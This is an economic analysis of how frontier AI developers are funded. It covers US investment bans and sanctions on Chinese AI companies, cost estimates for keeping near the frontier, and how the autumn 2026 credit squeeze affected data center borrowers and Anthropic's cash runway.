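In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to replace the thresholds with a ban on covered investments in Chinese developers of any AI system. The ban would probably cover most Chinese companies with an AI product, even those that build on someone else's model. The Treasury argues that no single benchmark or threshold can now identify advanced models. The Act did not require such a broad ban, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The Act calls for final regulations by March 13, 2027.

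The proposal would still let Americans buy publicly traded shares, as long as the shares carry no special rights. It would also exempt bank lending and underwriting, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A limited partner in a foreign fund would be exempt too if it has $2 million or less in the fund, or if it has a binding promise that the fund won't use its money for a banned deal.

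Enforcement has been light so far. The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. It imposed its first penalty, $200,000, on a company that had not reported its Chinese fund's investment of about $92,000 (National Law Review, *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026). The Treasury had also reportedly asked the venture firm Benchmark about its part in a $75 million funding round for Manus, an AI company (Torres Trade Law, *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors*, 2025). Under the proposal, a banned investment could cost an investor up to twice the amount invested, and the Treasury could force a sale.

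Venture firms already face larger penalties under asset-blocking sanctions. In 2025 the Treasury fined GVA Capital, a small San Francisco firm, $216 million over its dealings with a sanctioned Russian billionaire, according to Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Hits Venture Capital Firm With Maximum Penalty For Russia Sanctions Violations* (2025). A firm that had to choose would surely take more care to avoid dealing with a blocked investor than to report a purchase of shares.

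Even a perfectly enforced US outbound investment rule would stop little money. Foreign venture funds are assumed to have supplied $1 billion to Chinese AI companies in 2026, less than 1% of what China's four big technology companies are spending. The rule does not bind Gulf or Japanese funds, so they could replace some of the blocked money unless Washington threatened them with secondary sanctions.

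### How SenseTime and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong

SenseTime's Hong Kong share sale is the clearest test of the securities ban. The US Treasury put the company under the ban on December 10, 2021, the day it was due to price its shares, and accused it of developing software that could identify ethnic Uyghurs. American investors, including the private equity firm Silver Lake with a 3% stake, already owned part of SenseTime, according to Fortune (2021).

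SenseTime postponed the sale and refunded everyone who had applied for shares. Its cornerstone investors, who agree to buy before the public offer opens, had promised around $450 million. A source told The Financial Express (2021) that most would probably stay. Within ten days, the company relaunched the sale with $512 million from cornerstone investors (Lung and Li, 2021, *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*).

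SenseTime's shares began trading on December 30, 13 days later than planned. The company raised about $740 million, 4% less than the $768 million it had sought before the ban. It had earlier aimed for $1.5 billion to $2 billion, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions*. It lowered that target before the ban, so the ban can't explain the reduction. American demand might have raised the share price without the Treasury's ban.

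Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had been on the Entity List for a year when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and it later launched a much larger sale of shares and convertible bonds. These sales suggest that investors would fund a developer whose access to American chips was restricted. They are little evidence of how well a financial ban works, because the Entity List does not forbid Americans from buying Zhipu's shares.

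### What full blocking could add

Blocking a company's assets could affect far more money than a ban on buying its shares. Chinese banks provided $18.9 billion of ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan, and that money would still be available if only Western lenders withdrew. But the loan was in dollars, so if the United States had blocked ByteDance before September, New York banks would have had to refuse payments under it, and the full amount would have been at risk.

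| Measure | Money raised in 2026 that it would have affected |
|---|---|
| Outbound rule, as proposed | About $1 billion of venture funding (assumed) |
| Securities ban on Alibaba and Z.AI | American purchases within $15 billion of shares and convertible bonds |
| Entity List | None directly |
| Full blocking of ByteDance | Its whole $29.6 billion loan |

Unlike limits on lenders and investors, blocking could also reduce a company's own earnings, so it could hurt even a developer that funds itself. ByteDance earned at least $36 billion of revenue outside China in the first half of 2026. American advertisers and app stores would have to stop dealing with a blocked ByteDance, and many foreign ones would probably stop too. If it lost a third of its foreign revenue and its costs stayed the same, its half-year profit would fall by $12 billion, which is more than half.

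*Measuring Smartness* (Ahn and Ludema, 2016) compared Russian companies under American and European sanctions over Ukraine with similar Russian companies that were not sanctioned, before and after the sanctions began in 2014. The sanctioned companies lost about a third of their revenue and employees, and more than half the value of their assets, relative to the others.

Chinese developers would probably lose less, because their government has good reason to support them. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2020) found that sanctioned companies that were strategically important to the Russian government did better than other sanctioned companies, which is consistent with the government protecting them. The comparison between sanctioned and unsanctioned companies can also exaggerate the damage if customers moved from sanctioned companies to unsanctioned ones.

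Banks can also move business to their own foreign affiliates in places with weaker controls. *Freeze!* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2023), which uses German central bank data, found that banks in Germany reduced their business with countries that came under financial sanctions, while some of their affiliates in countries with laxer rules increased theirs.

### Yuan payments and retaliation

Blocking would do much less harm to a developer that raises and spends its money in yuan. DeepSeek's investors are almost all Chinese, and it can pay its staff, electricity bills and Chinese chip suppliers without any payment leaving the country. It would lose some foreign customers and find it harder to rent computing power abroad.

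China opened the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System in 2015. It handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, and its payments don't have to go through a bank in New York. But the system moves only yuan, and a data center owner that owes dollars to its lenders may not want to be paid in yuan. Foreign banks may also refuse yuan payments if they fear secondary sanctions.

The United States has been reluctant to use even its milder tools on the best-known developers. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but by June 2026 the Commerce Department had held off listing it and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the government has since banned DeepSeek's products from federal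 civilian computer systems. The ban takes away some of DeepSeek's sales but does not restrict its funding.

China has retaliated against American measures before. In October 2025 it barred 14 defense and intelligence organisations from trading with or investing in China, and announced more limits on rare earth exports the same day, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025). In 2026, a week after the Zhisuan sanctions hit a small start-up and a venture firm, China proposed rules that would let it ban new investment and trade by foreign companies it accused of stealing Chinese trade secrets, Steptoe reported. Blocking Tencent or Alibaba would probably bring a much stronger response, and rare earth limits could hurt the makers of American data center equipment.

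A trading ban would also lose American shareholders money. If they owned a fifth of a Chinese technology company worth $400 billion and had to sell at a 15% discount, they would lose $12 billion, while the company would lose no cash. In January 2021 the American government considered banning investment in Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu but dropped the idea, partly because of the likely effect on markets.

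Courts can also limit these measures. In late October 2026 a federal judge blocked some of the restrictions resulting from Alibaba's inclusion on the Pentagon's list, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, which cites Reuters. Asset blocking would be harder to challenge, because American courts usually defer to the president when he declares an emergency over a foreign threat.

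## How much capital a developer needs to stay near the frontier

Whether a developer can fund itself depends on how much it must spend to keep up with the best models. Published figures range from less than $6 million to more than $400 billion, mainly because they measure different things.

### How far behind still counts as near

In this section, a developer is near the frontier if its newest model stays within six months of the world's best for three years. A model is six months behind if it performs about as well as the best model did six months earlier. The three-year requirement excludes a developer that spends all its money on one good model and then drops out.

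The choice of a six-month limit matters because some developers are close to it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch's capabilities index is eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks, where the leading open-weight model is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Z.AI could therefore fall within or outside the limit, depending on which measure is used. These lags are for whichever open model is best at the time, so a single developer is probably further behind on average.

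### One training run, a year of research and a cluster of chips

DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of under $6 million covers one training run of its V3 model. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million, and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments.

The figure is plausible for what it covers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

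**cost of a run = operations ÷ (operations a chip could do in an hour × share it achieves in practice) × price of a chip hour**

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Each of DeepSeek's chips could do at most 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the number format used for training. If the chips ran at 15% to 35% of that speed and rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour each, the training run cost between $3 million and $12 million.

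Besides the final training run, a developer pays for experiments, artificial training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 12.3% at Z.AI and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, it spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing, excluding staff pay.

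Buying the chips costs even more. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for about two months. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the cluster would have cost about $82 million, almost 15 times as much as the training run.

The method of pricing computing power can also double an estimate of training cost. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that pricing a training run at public cloud rental rates gave about twice the cost of hardware depreciation and electricity. They expected cloud rates to overstate the true cost, because most frontier developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

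### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic's accounts are a better guide to what competing at the frontier costs. In September its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's index, two points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic used much less computing power than OpenAI to reach that score, so its costs are closer to the minimum needed to compete there.

The 2025 and first-half figures come from Anthropic's filing, as reported by Financial Express, Business Today and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*. Total operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss.

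| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating costs | Of which computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $12.65 billion | $7.33 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $16.98 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $0.57 billion | $17.4 billion | Nearly $10 billion |

Anthropic spent more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. In 2024 its costs had been only $3.4 billion.

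These totals include the cost of serving customers, which a developer could avoid by not selling its models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, based on its third-quarter rate. If research and training take 40% to 60% of that, they cost $16 billion to $24 billion. thezvi says Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them do research and each costs $2 million a year, including shares, they add about $5 billion. Anthropic's research bill would then be $21 billion to $29 billion a year, with a midpoint of $25 billion.

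Anthropic has needed far less capital from investors than it has spent. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only $9.4 billion of its investors' money since it was founded. A newcomer could not count on doing the same, because payments from customers covered most of Anthropic's spending this year and other companies built most of its data centers.

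### OpenAI and Z.AI

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, 2.7 times Anthropic's. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) first reported the audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs), OpenAI's research and development costs more than doubled from $7.8 billion in 2024, and it spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing. A developer can stay near the frontier without matching OpenAI's advertising, and Anthropic's record suggests that it doesn't have to match OpenAI's research budget either.

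Z.AI spent only $312 million in the first half of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. That included $183 million on research computing, $72 million on staff and $9 million on serving customers. At that rate, it would have spent about $620 million in the year, a twentieth of Anthropic's costs. MiniMax spent $314 million in nine months. Both companies have raised much more money since then and probably spend more, so these figures are a poor guide to what it costs to keep up now.

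### Renting and owning

A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chief executive has said a gigawatt costs up to $50 billion (The Information). OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Building that much capacity at $38 billion a gigawatt would cost $72 billion, about four times what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025.

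Suppose a landlord builds one gigawatt and wants its $38 billion back over six years with a 10% return. It would have to charge about $9.6 billion a year, including running costs.

| | Rent | Own |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays in the first year | $9.6 billion | $38.9 billion |
| Developer pays over six years | $58 billion | $43 billion |
| Who finds the $38 billion | The landlord | The developer |

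Renting cuts the first year's bill by three-quarters, but the landlord still has to find $38 billion, often from lenders.

Landlords usually want long commitments before they build. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure since the end of 2025, under agreements lasting one to 20 years, according to Business Today. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* reports that some of the capacity will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. At least $265.6 billion falls due by June 2030, or about $66 billion a year over four years, which is almost exactly Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Under its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, Anthropic must pay $252 billion even if it doesn't use the computing.

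Renting computing capacity at short notice can be expensive. This year Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. That is twice Anthropic's whole computing bill for 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium.

### Why catching up costs less than leading

The cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 study, which covers 45 models. Meanwhile, matching a given level of performance gets cheaper. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, and in 2024 Epoch researchers estimated that for language models it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. That estimate is now old, but combined with the improvement in chips,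 it implies that the cost falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year.

If the best training run now costs $1 billion, last year's best cost about $417 million. With today's chips and methods, a developer could match last year's model for about $113 million. Staying a year behind would therefore cut the cost of a run to about a ninth. The next table starts from Anthropic's $25 billion research bill and assumes that the whole bill falls in the same proportion.

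| Distance behind the leader | Share of the leader's cost | Research bill this year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $25 billion |
| 4 months | 48% | $12 billion |
| 6 months | 34% | $8 billion |
| 12 months | 11% | $3 billion |

Salaries may not fall this fast, which would make the lower rows too optimistic. But followers can also skip some experiments by reading the leaders' papers, learning from rumours or training on the output of better models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training.

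If followers need fewer experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research computing. The evidence is mixed. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but it drops to about 12% when its video models are excluded, and Z.AI's is also about 12%. Z.AI's 2025 costs were a smaller fraction of Anthropic's than the table gives for a developer a year behind. Either catching up costs less than this estimate, or Z.AI was more than a year behind.

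A developer that stays a fixed time behind the leader must still increase its spending as fast as the leader does. If staying six months behind costs $8 billion in the first year and that cost grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, it would reach $19 billion in the second year and $46 billion in the third, for a three-year total of $73 billion.

| Yearly growth in costs | Three-year cost of staying six months behind |
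|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $38 billion |
| 2.4 times | $73 billion |
| 4 times | $168 billion |

Anthropic's total spending on computing has recently quadrupled each year and OpenAI's has tripled, by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because they serve more customers. Growth that fast probably can't last, because the two companies already used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025 and can outgrow the rest of the industry only until they use most of it. After that, Epoch AI calculates, worldwide AI capital spending would have to more than double annually for them to keep quadrupling their computing each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

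A reasonable minimum is therefore $38 billion to $73 billion over three years for a developer that rents its computing and has no revenue. Paying customers would reduce the capital it needs.

### Who could pay for three years

Three budgets give a rough idea of which companies and governments could afford this:

- **$5 billion a year** would put a developer about nine months behind the leader at first, and further behind as costs rose.
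- **$15 billion a year** would be enough to stay within six months if costs grew 1.5 times a year, but not if they grew 2.4 times.
- **$40 billion a year** would be enough in both cases. If costs grew 2.4 times a year, the $47 billion left over could buy a one-gigawatt data center.

The next table counts the money each company already holds plus a third of its operating cash flow over three years, assuming its existing business needs the other two-thirds. For ByteDance, it uses profit instead of operating cash flow, which the company does not publish. It excludes revenue from the new models.

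| | Money available over three years | $5 billion a year | $15 billion a year | $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $455 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | About $183 billion, with $30 billion kept in reserve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $168 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $170 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | About $237 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if customers pay for their own computing |
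| OpenAI | At most $87 billion from its March round, less spending since | Yes | Probably | Needs outside money |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $86 billion from its listing, less spending since | Yes | Probably | Needs outside money |
| Tencent | About $179 billion, mostly shares in other companies | Yes | Yes | Only by selling many of those shares |
| ByteDance | About $40 billion, plus undisclosed cash | Yes | Probably | Needs outside money |
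| Alibaba | About $42 billion | Yes | Just short | Needs outside money |
| DeepSeek | About $23 billion | Yes | Needs outside money | Needs outside money |
| Z.AI | About $6 billion | Needs outside money | Needs outside money | Needs outside money |
| Kuwait's sovereign fund | About $1 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes, by selling investments |
| Saudi Arabia's PIF | About $900 billion, much of it hard to sell | Yes | Only with asset sales or loans | Needs outside money |
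| China's national AI fund | $9 billion | Needs outside money | Needs outside money | Needs outside money |
| American or Chinese government | Taxes and borrowing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British government | Taxes and borrowing | Yes | Yes, if Parliament agrees | Unlikely |

Anthropic's place in the table is recent. Its $237 billion consists of what it held in June plus the roughly $105 billion it raised in November, and it has promised to spend much of its future cash on computing. If half its customers left, its computing bill rose to the promised $66 billion a year, and its other costs stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would lose about $62 billion a year and its money would last almost four years. Lenders and investors could stop it from expanding by withdrawing, but they could not quickly push it away from the frontier.

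OpenAI is less independent of investors. Its annualized revenue was more than $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). But its computing alone will cost about $50 billion this year, so it still needs investors' money to grow.

Even companies that could pay for everything themselves use outside money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta was aiming in October to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. SpaceX, which has enough money for the middle budget, agreed to a $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease chips and servers. Without outside money, Meta could still afford a frontier laboratory but would have to build fewer data centers for its other businesses.

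A government that runs a deficit also pays with borrowed money, but its bondholders don't choose how it spends the money. For Britain, $15 billion a year would be less than 1% of public spending, and $40 billion would be roughly half its defence budget.

Such a country would face obstacles besides money. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. They conclude that most states could run and adapt existing models themselves but could not train new ones at the leaders' pace.

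## Whether dearer money slows the leading developers

Higher financing costs slow a developer only if it would have built more with cheaper financing. If chips, electricity or permits run short before money does, the developer can lose some of its funding and still build as much.

Suppose a company is planning data centers for next year. It has permits and power for 400 megawatts and can get enough chips for 500.

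| | Cheap money | Moderate squeeze | Severe squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its money would pay for | 600 MW | 450 MW | 300 MW |
| What its chips would fill | 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| What its permits and power allow | 400 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| What it builds | 400 MW | 400 MW | 300 MW |

The company builds the smallest of the three amounts. The moderate squeeze cuts its funding by a quarter but does not change how much it builds, while the severe one cuts funding by half and building by a quarter. The formula for reach would predict a larger cut in building in both cases, because it assumes the company would have spent every dollar it lost.

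Developers order chips and start building data centers a year or more before they use them. Loans that were too expensive in November 2026 may therefore lead to fewer data centers in 2028, even if they did not change spending in 2026.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

In October 2026, investors became much more cautious about AI debt. Mint, citing the Financial Times, links this to OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing, slower sales growth at Anthropic and doubts about whether AI revenue would ever justify the industry's borrowing. The consultancy Gartner estimated that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but that they might get no more than $3.6 trillion. Yields on US government bonds were also high, which raised the base interest rate for every borrower.

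CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar in October. By November 10 some yielded more than 16%, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). An investor who pays $80 for a bond that pays $9.75 a year and returns $100 after five years earns almost 16% a year. CoreWeave still pays only $9.75 a year on such a bond, but it would have to offer a much higher interest rate on new ones.

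Bonds for Meta's Hyperion data center fell to just under 92 cents on the dollar, and those for Project Excalibur, a Microsoft data center, fell to less than 88. An 8% fall on Hyperion's $27 billion of bonds gives the bondholders a paper loss of about $2 billion. It doesn't reduce the construction budget, though Meta may have to pay more to borrow for its next campus.

The table shows how the main borrowers fared between late October and late November.

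| Borrower | New money | Price | Building plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $25 billion of bonds | 6.15% on bonds due in 2046 | 2026 forecast cut by $5 billion because suppliers delivered late |
| Alphabet | €6 billion of bonds | Lower than Meta's | 2026 forecast unchanged |
| Meta | $15 billion and €9 billion of bonds | 7.35% on bonds due in 2046 | Bottom of 2026 range raised to $135 billion |
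| Oracle | $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares | 8.65% on bonds due in 2046 | Promise to raise no more through 2030 |
| CoreWeave | About $9 billion of customer prepayments expected | More than 16% on some existing bonds | Bottom of 2026 range raised by $2 billion |
| QTS, a data center company | $300 million of the $800 million it sought | 2.45 percentage points over benchmarks on the first $100 million | No direct effect, because the money was for refinancing |
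| DayOne, a data center company in Singapore | None of the $5 billion it hoped for | Listing on hold | Unknown |
| Anthropic | $107.3 billion of shares, including the founders' | $83 a share | About $895 billion of commitments |

### What the higher prices cost

Most of the interest on these bonds was due to government bond yields. To borrow until 2046, Microsoft paid 0.85 percentage points more than the US government, Meta 2 points more and Oracle 3.35 points more. Without these margins, all three would have paid about 5.3%. Oracle (2026) confirmed its 8.65% rate, and *Meta Anleihe* (2026), a German article based on SEC filings, gives the rates for Microsoft and Meta.

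Oracle's margin on 2046 bonds had been 1.7 points in February, according to *Oracle Anleihe* (2026). Its margins on shorter bonds rose by 1.45 to 1.75 points. Across the $10 billion, the increase costs Oracle about $160 million a year, or 0.3% of the roughly $50 billion it is investing this year. Oracle still pays the old rates on its older bonds.

The effect on Meta was even smaller. Its 30-year bonds carried a margin 0.9 percentage points higher than in April, according to CoinGape's *Meta Launches First Ever Euro Denominated Bond Offering*. If the margin rose that much on the whole $15 billion, Meta pays an extra $135 million a year, about 0.1% of its capital spending. Craig Brothers, a portfolio manager cited by CoinGape, said that the bond market was trying to discipline these companies by charging them more, but that they were willing to pay.

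Borrowers also waited for a better moment. Microsoft's sale on October 29 was the first by a large technology company in almost three months, and investors ordered $115 billion of bonds, according to Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia in *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle*. Oracle, Alphabet and Meta followed within a week, and the four companies together sold about $67 billion of bonds in that week. The credit rating agency Fitch counted $277 billion for hyperscalers in the year to November 11, according to a second German article also titled *Meta Anleihe* (2026). The four companies therefore raised roughly a quarter of that total in one week, during the squeeze.

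Some borrowers could not get all the money they wanted at a price they would accept. Blackstone, which owns QTS, refused to offer much higher yields because that could have raised borrowing costs for its other companies, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Other investors could not buy more at any price because they already held so much QTS debt. The $800 million was meant to repay bank loans, so those loans stay in place. QTS can continue building, but its banks have less room to lend to other borrowers.

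Brill (2026) writes in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that investors also increasingly want the protection of faster repayment, finished buildings and stronger leases. He manages bonds at Invesco, which may own some of this debt. He also notes that the average margin on American investment-grade bonds was still below 0.8 percentage points at the end of November, so lenders were more worried about particular AI borrowers than about companies in general.

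### Spending plans after the sell-off

Microsoft was the only company in the table that lowered its 2026 spending forecast, and it wasn't short of money. Its operations brought in $58 billion between July and September, and its free cash flow was $18.6 billion (Business Today's *Microsoft raises $25 billion as AI investments accelerate*, 2026). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said some outside suppliers of computing had delivered late, and that spending would speed up when the capacity arrived (Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*, 2026).

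Financing problems could still have contributed, because the suppliers include neoclouds, which depend on loans. But the late deliveries were due between July and September, before the worst of the sell-off. The cut is also only 3% of Microsoft's planned spending.

Alphabet kept its 2026 capital spending forecast at $195 billion to $205 billion and still expects a large increase in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). Meta's forecast is now $135 billion to $145 billion (Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026)). Both companies needed outside money for these plans and were able to get it.

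CoreWeave also raised the low end of its 2026 forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion because it expected to install equipment sooner than planned. It kept its target of more than 1.85 gigawatts by the end of the year. Most of the equipment must have had funding before October, so the increase is weak evidence about 2027.

Money will probably limit CoreWeave's growth in 2027. Its chief executive told analysts it could sell all its capacity to waiting customers immediately, and its finance chief expects the parent company to borrow less than $5 billion through 2027, according to Gulf News. If lenders to its chip vehicles still provide $85 of every $100, that $5 billion would support about $33 billion of purchases. If worries about chip prices cut their share to $54, as in the earlier fast-depreciation example, it would support only $11 billion. Customer prepayments would add to either figure.

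Oracle is the clearest case of a large company changing its plans under pressure from investors. It told them it would raise only $20 billion more through 2030, then raised all of it within days, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*. S&P had downgraded it in July to BBB−, one notch above junk. Investors ordered up to $38 billion of the new bonds, so Oracle could have borrowed more, but its shares fell 9% on the day it announced the fundraising.

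Oracle's promise leaves it little room. Its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion in its latest quarter, and it doesn't expect to generate more cash than it spends until December 2027. Five more quarters at the latest rate would use $27 billion. Oracle would have to cover the remaining $7 billion by drawing on its existing cash, earning more or building more slowly. Slower building could leave OpenAI with less computing capacity in 2027 or 2028.

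Hyperscalers will need more outside money in 2027, when Brill expects their combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion. A credit squeeze that barely affected their construction in 2026 could have a larger effect then, especially at Meta and Oracle.

AI laboratories do not publish their training schedules. If one of them postponed a large training run because computing had become too expensive, outsiders might notice only when its next model arrived late.

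### Why some data centers stopped

Developers were already abandoning data centers before credit tightened. Cancellations doubled in the third quarter, when companies halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Attributing every project that stopped in November to the autumn credit squeeze would therefore overstate its effect.

Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt Stargate campus planned in New Mexico, would have more computing capacity than OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. HSBC sold about $300 million of the project's $18 billion construction loan at roughly 85 cents on the dollar, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*. Before the sale, the project's air and pipeline permits had been delayed, and Oracle had told the developer that events outside its control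 might let it postpone payments. The permit problems lowered the loan's value, and expensive credit did not cause the delay.

Fermi's Matador site in Texas is close to collapse for a different reason. Fermi has no firmly committed customer and stopped construction last winter, long before the sell-off, according to Antena 3's *Eșecul proiectului Matador din Texas anunță o lovitură pentru mogulii tech*. The company has lost almost 95% of its market value in a year. Cheaper loans would have helped it survive longer, but without a tenant it would have had little reason to finish the site.

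A neocloud can also fall behind while lenders are still willing to fund it. IREN raised $363 million from six lenders in late October, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*. By November 7 it had pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue back to 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

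DayOne's postponed listing involves both market conditions and a blacklisted customer. The company was already reconsidering the share sale by October 21, when investors were selling data center shares, and had put it on hold by November 20. It also rented space to Megaspeed, a cloud company that the United States blacklisted on November 23. Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that DayOne must cut its ties to Megaspeed before it can list. DayOne raised $4.5 billion privately in June, so the delay may not stop its construction soon.

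Permits and power will probably limit construction for some time. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the American capacity planned for 2027 to start on time, and about 50% of that planned for 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Lenders now check permits and local support more carefully before they lend.

It therefore matters which projects lose funding. Suppose companies plan 100 sites, of which 60 can open on time, and lenders fund only 80. If the lenders choose at random, about 48 sites will open on time. If they reject only sites that lack permits and could not open on time anyway, all 60 will. Karen Fang, who runs infrastructure finance at Bank of America, told Reuters that she looks mainly at whether a project is ready to proceed and whether it is creditworthy. If lenders choose this way, a credit squeeze would delay few of the sites that could otherwise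 open on time.

### How a deliberate rule would differ

A regulator could stop more building than the market did, even if both removed the same amount of money. If a rule cut every bank's data center lending by a fifth, some banks might run out of unready projects to refuse and have to turn down good ones.

A ban on buying the bonds would also have stopped Oracle, which got its $10 billion by offering up to 8.65%.

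In October, banks, bondholders and shareholders all became more cautious together, which left neoclouds with fewer other sources of funding than they would have after a rule on banks alone. Such a rule may therefore affect CoreWeave less than the autumn squeeze did.

It may also understate what a broader rule would do to the strongest borrowers. Some investors who were avoiding riskier technology debt were glad to buy Microsoft's AAA bonds. A limit on all AI bonds would have restricted Microsoft as well as CoreWeave, although Microsoft could have paid for its 2026 plans with its own cash.

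Other events make the autumn hard to interpret. Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, which made investors expect more regulation of AI, and Nvidia was in turmoil the same month. If data center spending falls in 2027, the effects of credit will be very hard to separate from those of politics, permits and weaker demand.

The squeeze had also lasted only about two months by the end of November, and Alphabet could wait almost three months between bond sales without changing its plans. A rule could last for years. Whether a developer stayed near the frontier would then depend on how much cash it had and how fast it was spending it.

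### How long Anthropic could go without new money

Anthropic sold shares while investors were turning against AI companies, and still received more orders than it could fill. BlackRock got about half of the roughly $10 billion of shares it wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

Anthropic held $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and the November share sales brought this to about $237 billion. It must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

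At $69.8 billion a year, $237 billion would last 3.4 years. This estimate leaves out salaries and other costs, which were about $7.5 billion in the third quarter, or $30 billion a year. It also leaves out revenue, which was running at about $68 billion a year.

| Assumption | Yearly shortfall | How long $237 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue and no costs besides the commitments | $70 billion | 3.4 years |
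| No revenue, but other costs continue | $100 billion | 2.4 years |
| Revenue and other costs stay at the third-quarter rate | $32 billion | 7.4 years |
| The same, but commitments rise to $103 billion a year | $65 billion | 3.6 years |

The last row is the most useful because Anthropic's payments will rise. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, of which about $826 billion will remain after the first year. If this fell due evenly over the following eight years, Anthropic would owe $103 billion a year, but the eight years are an assumption and some of the contracts last much longer. Anthropic's revenue would have to reach $133 billion a year, about twice its third-quarter rate, to cover these payments and its other costs without using its savings.

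Anthropic could pay its bills for more than two years even with no revenue, so a credit squeeze starting now would be unlikely to force it to cut research quickly.

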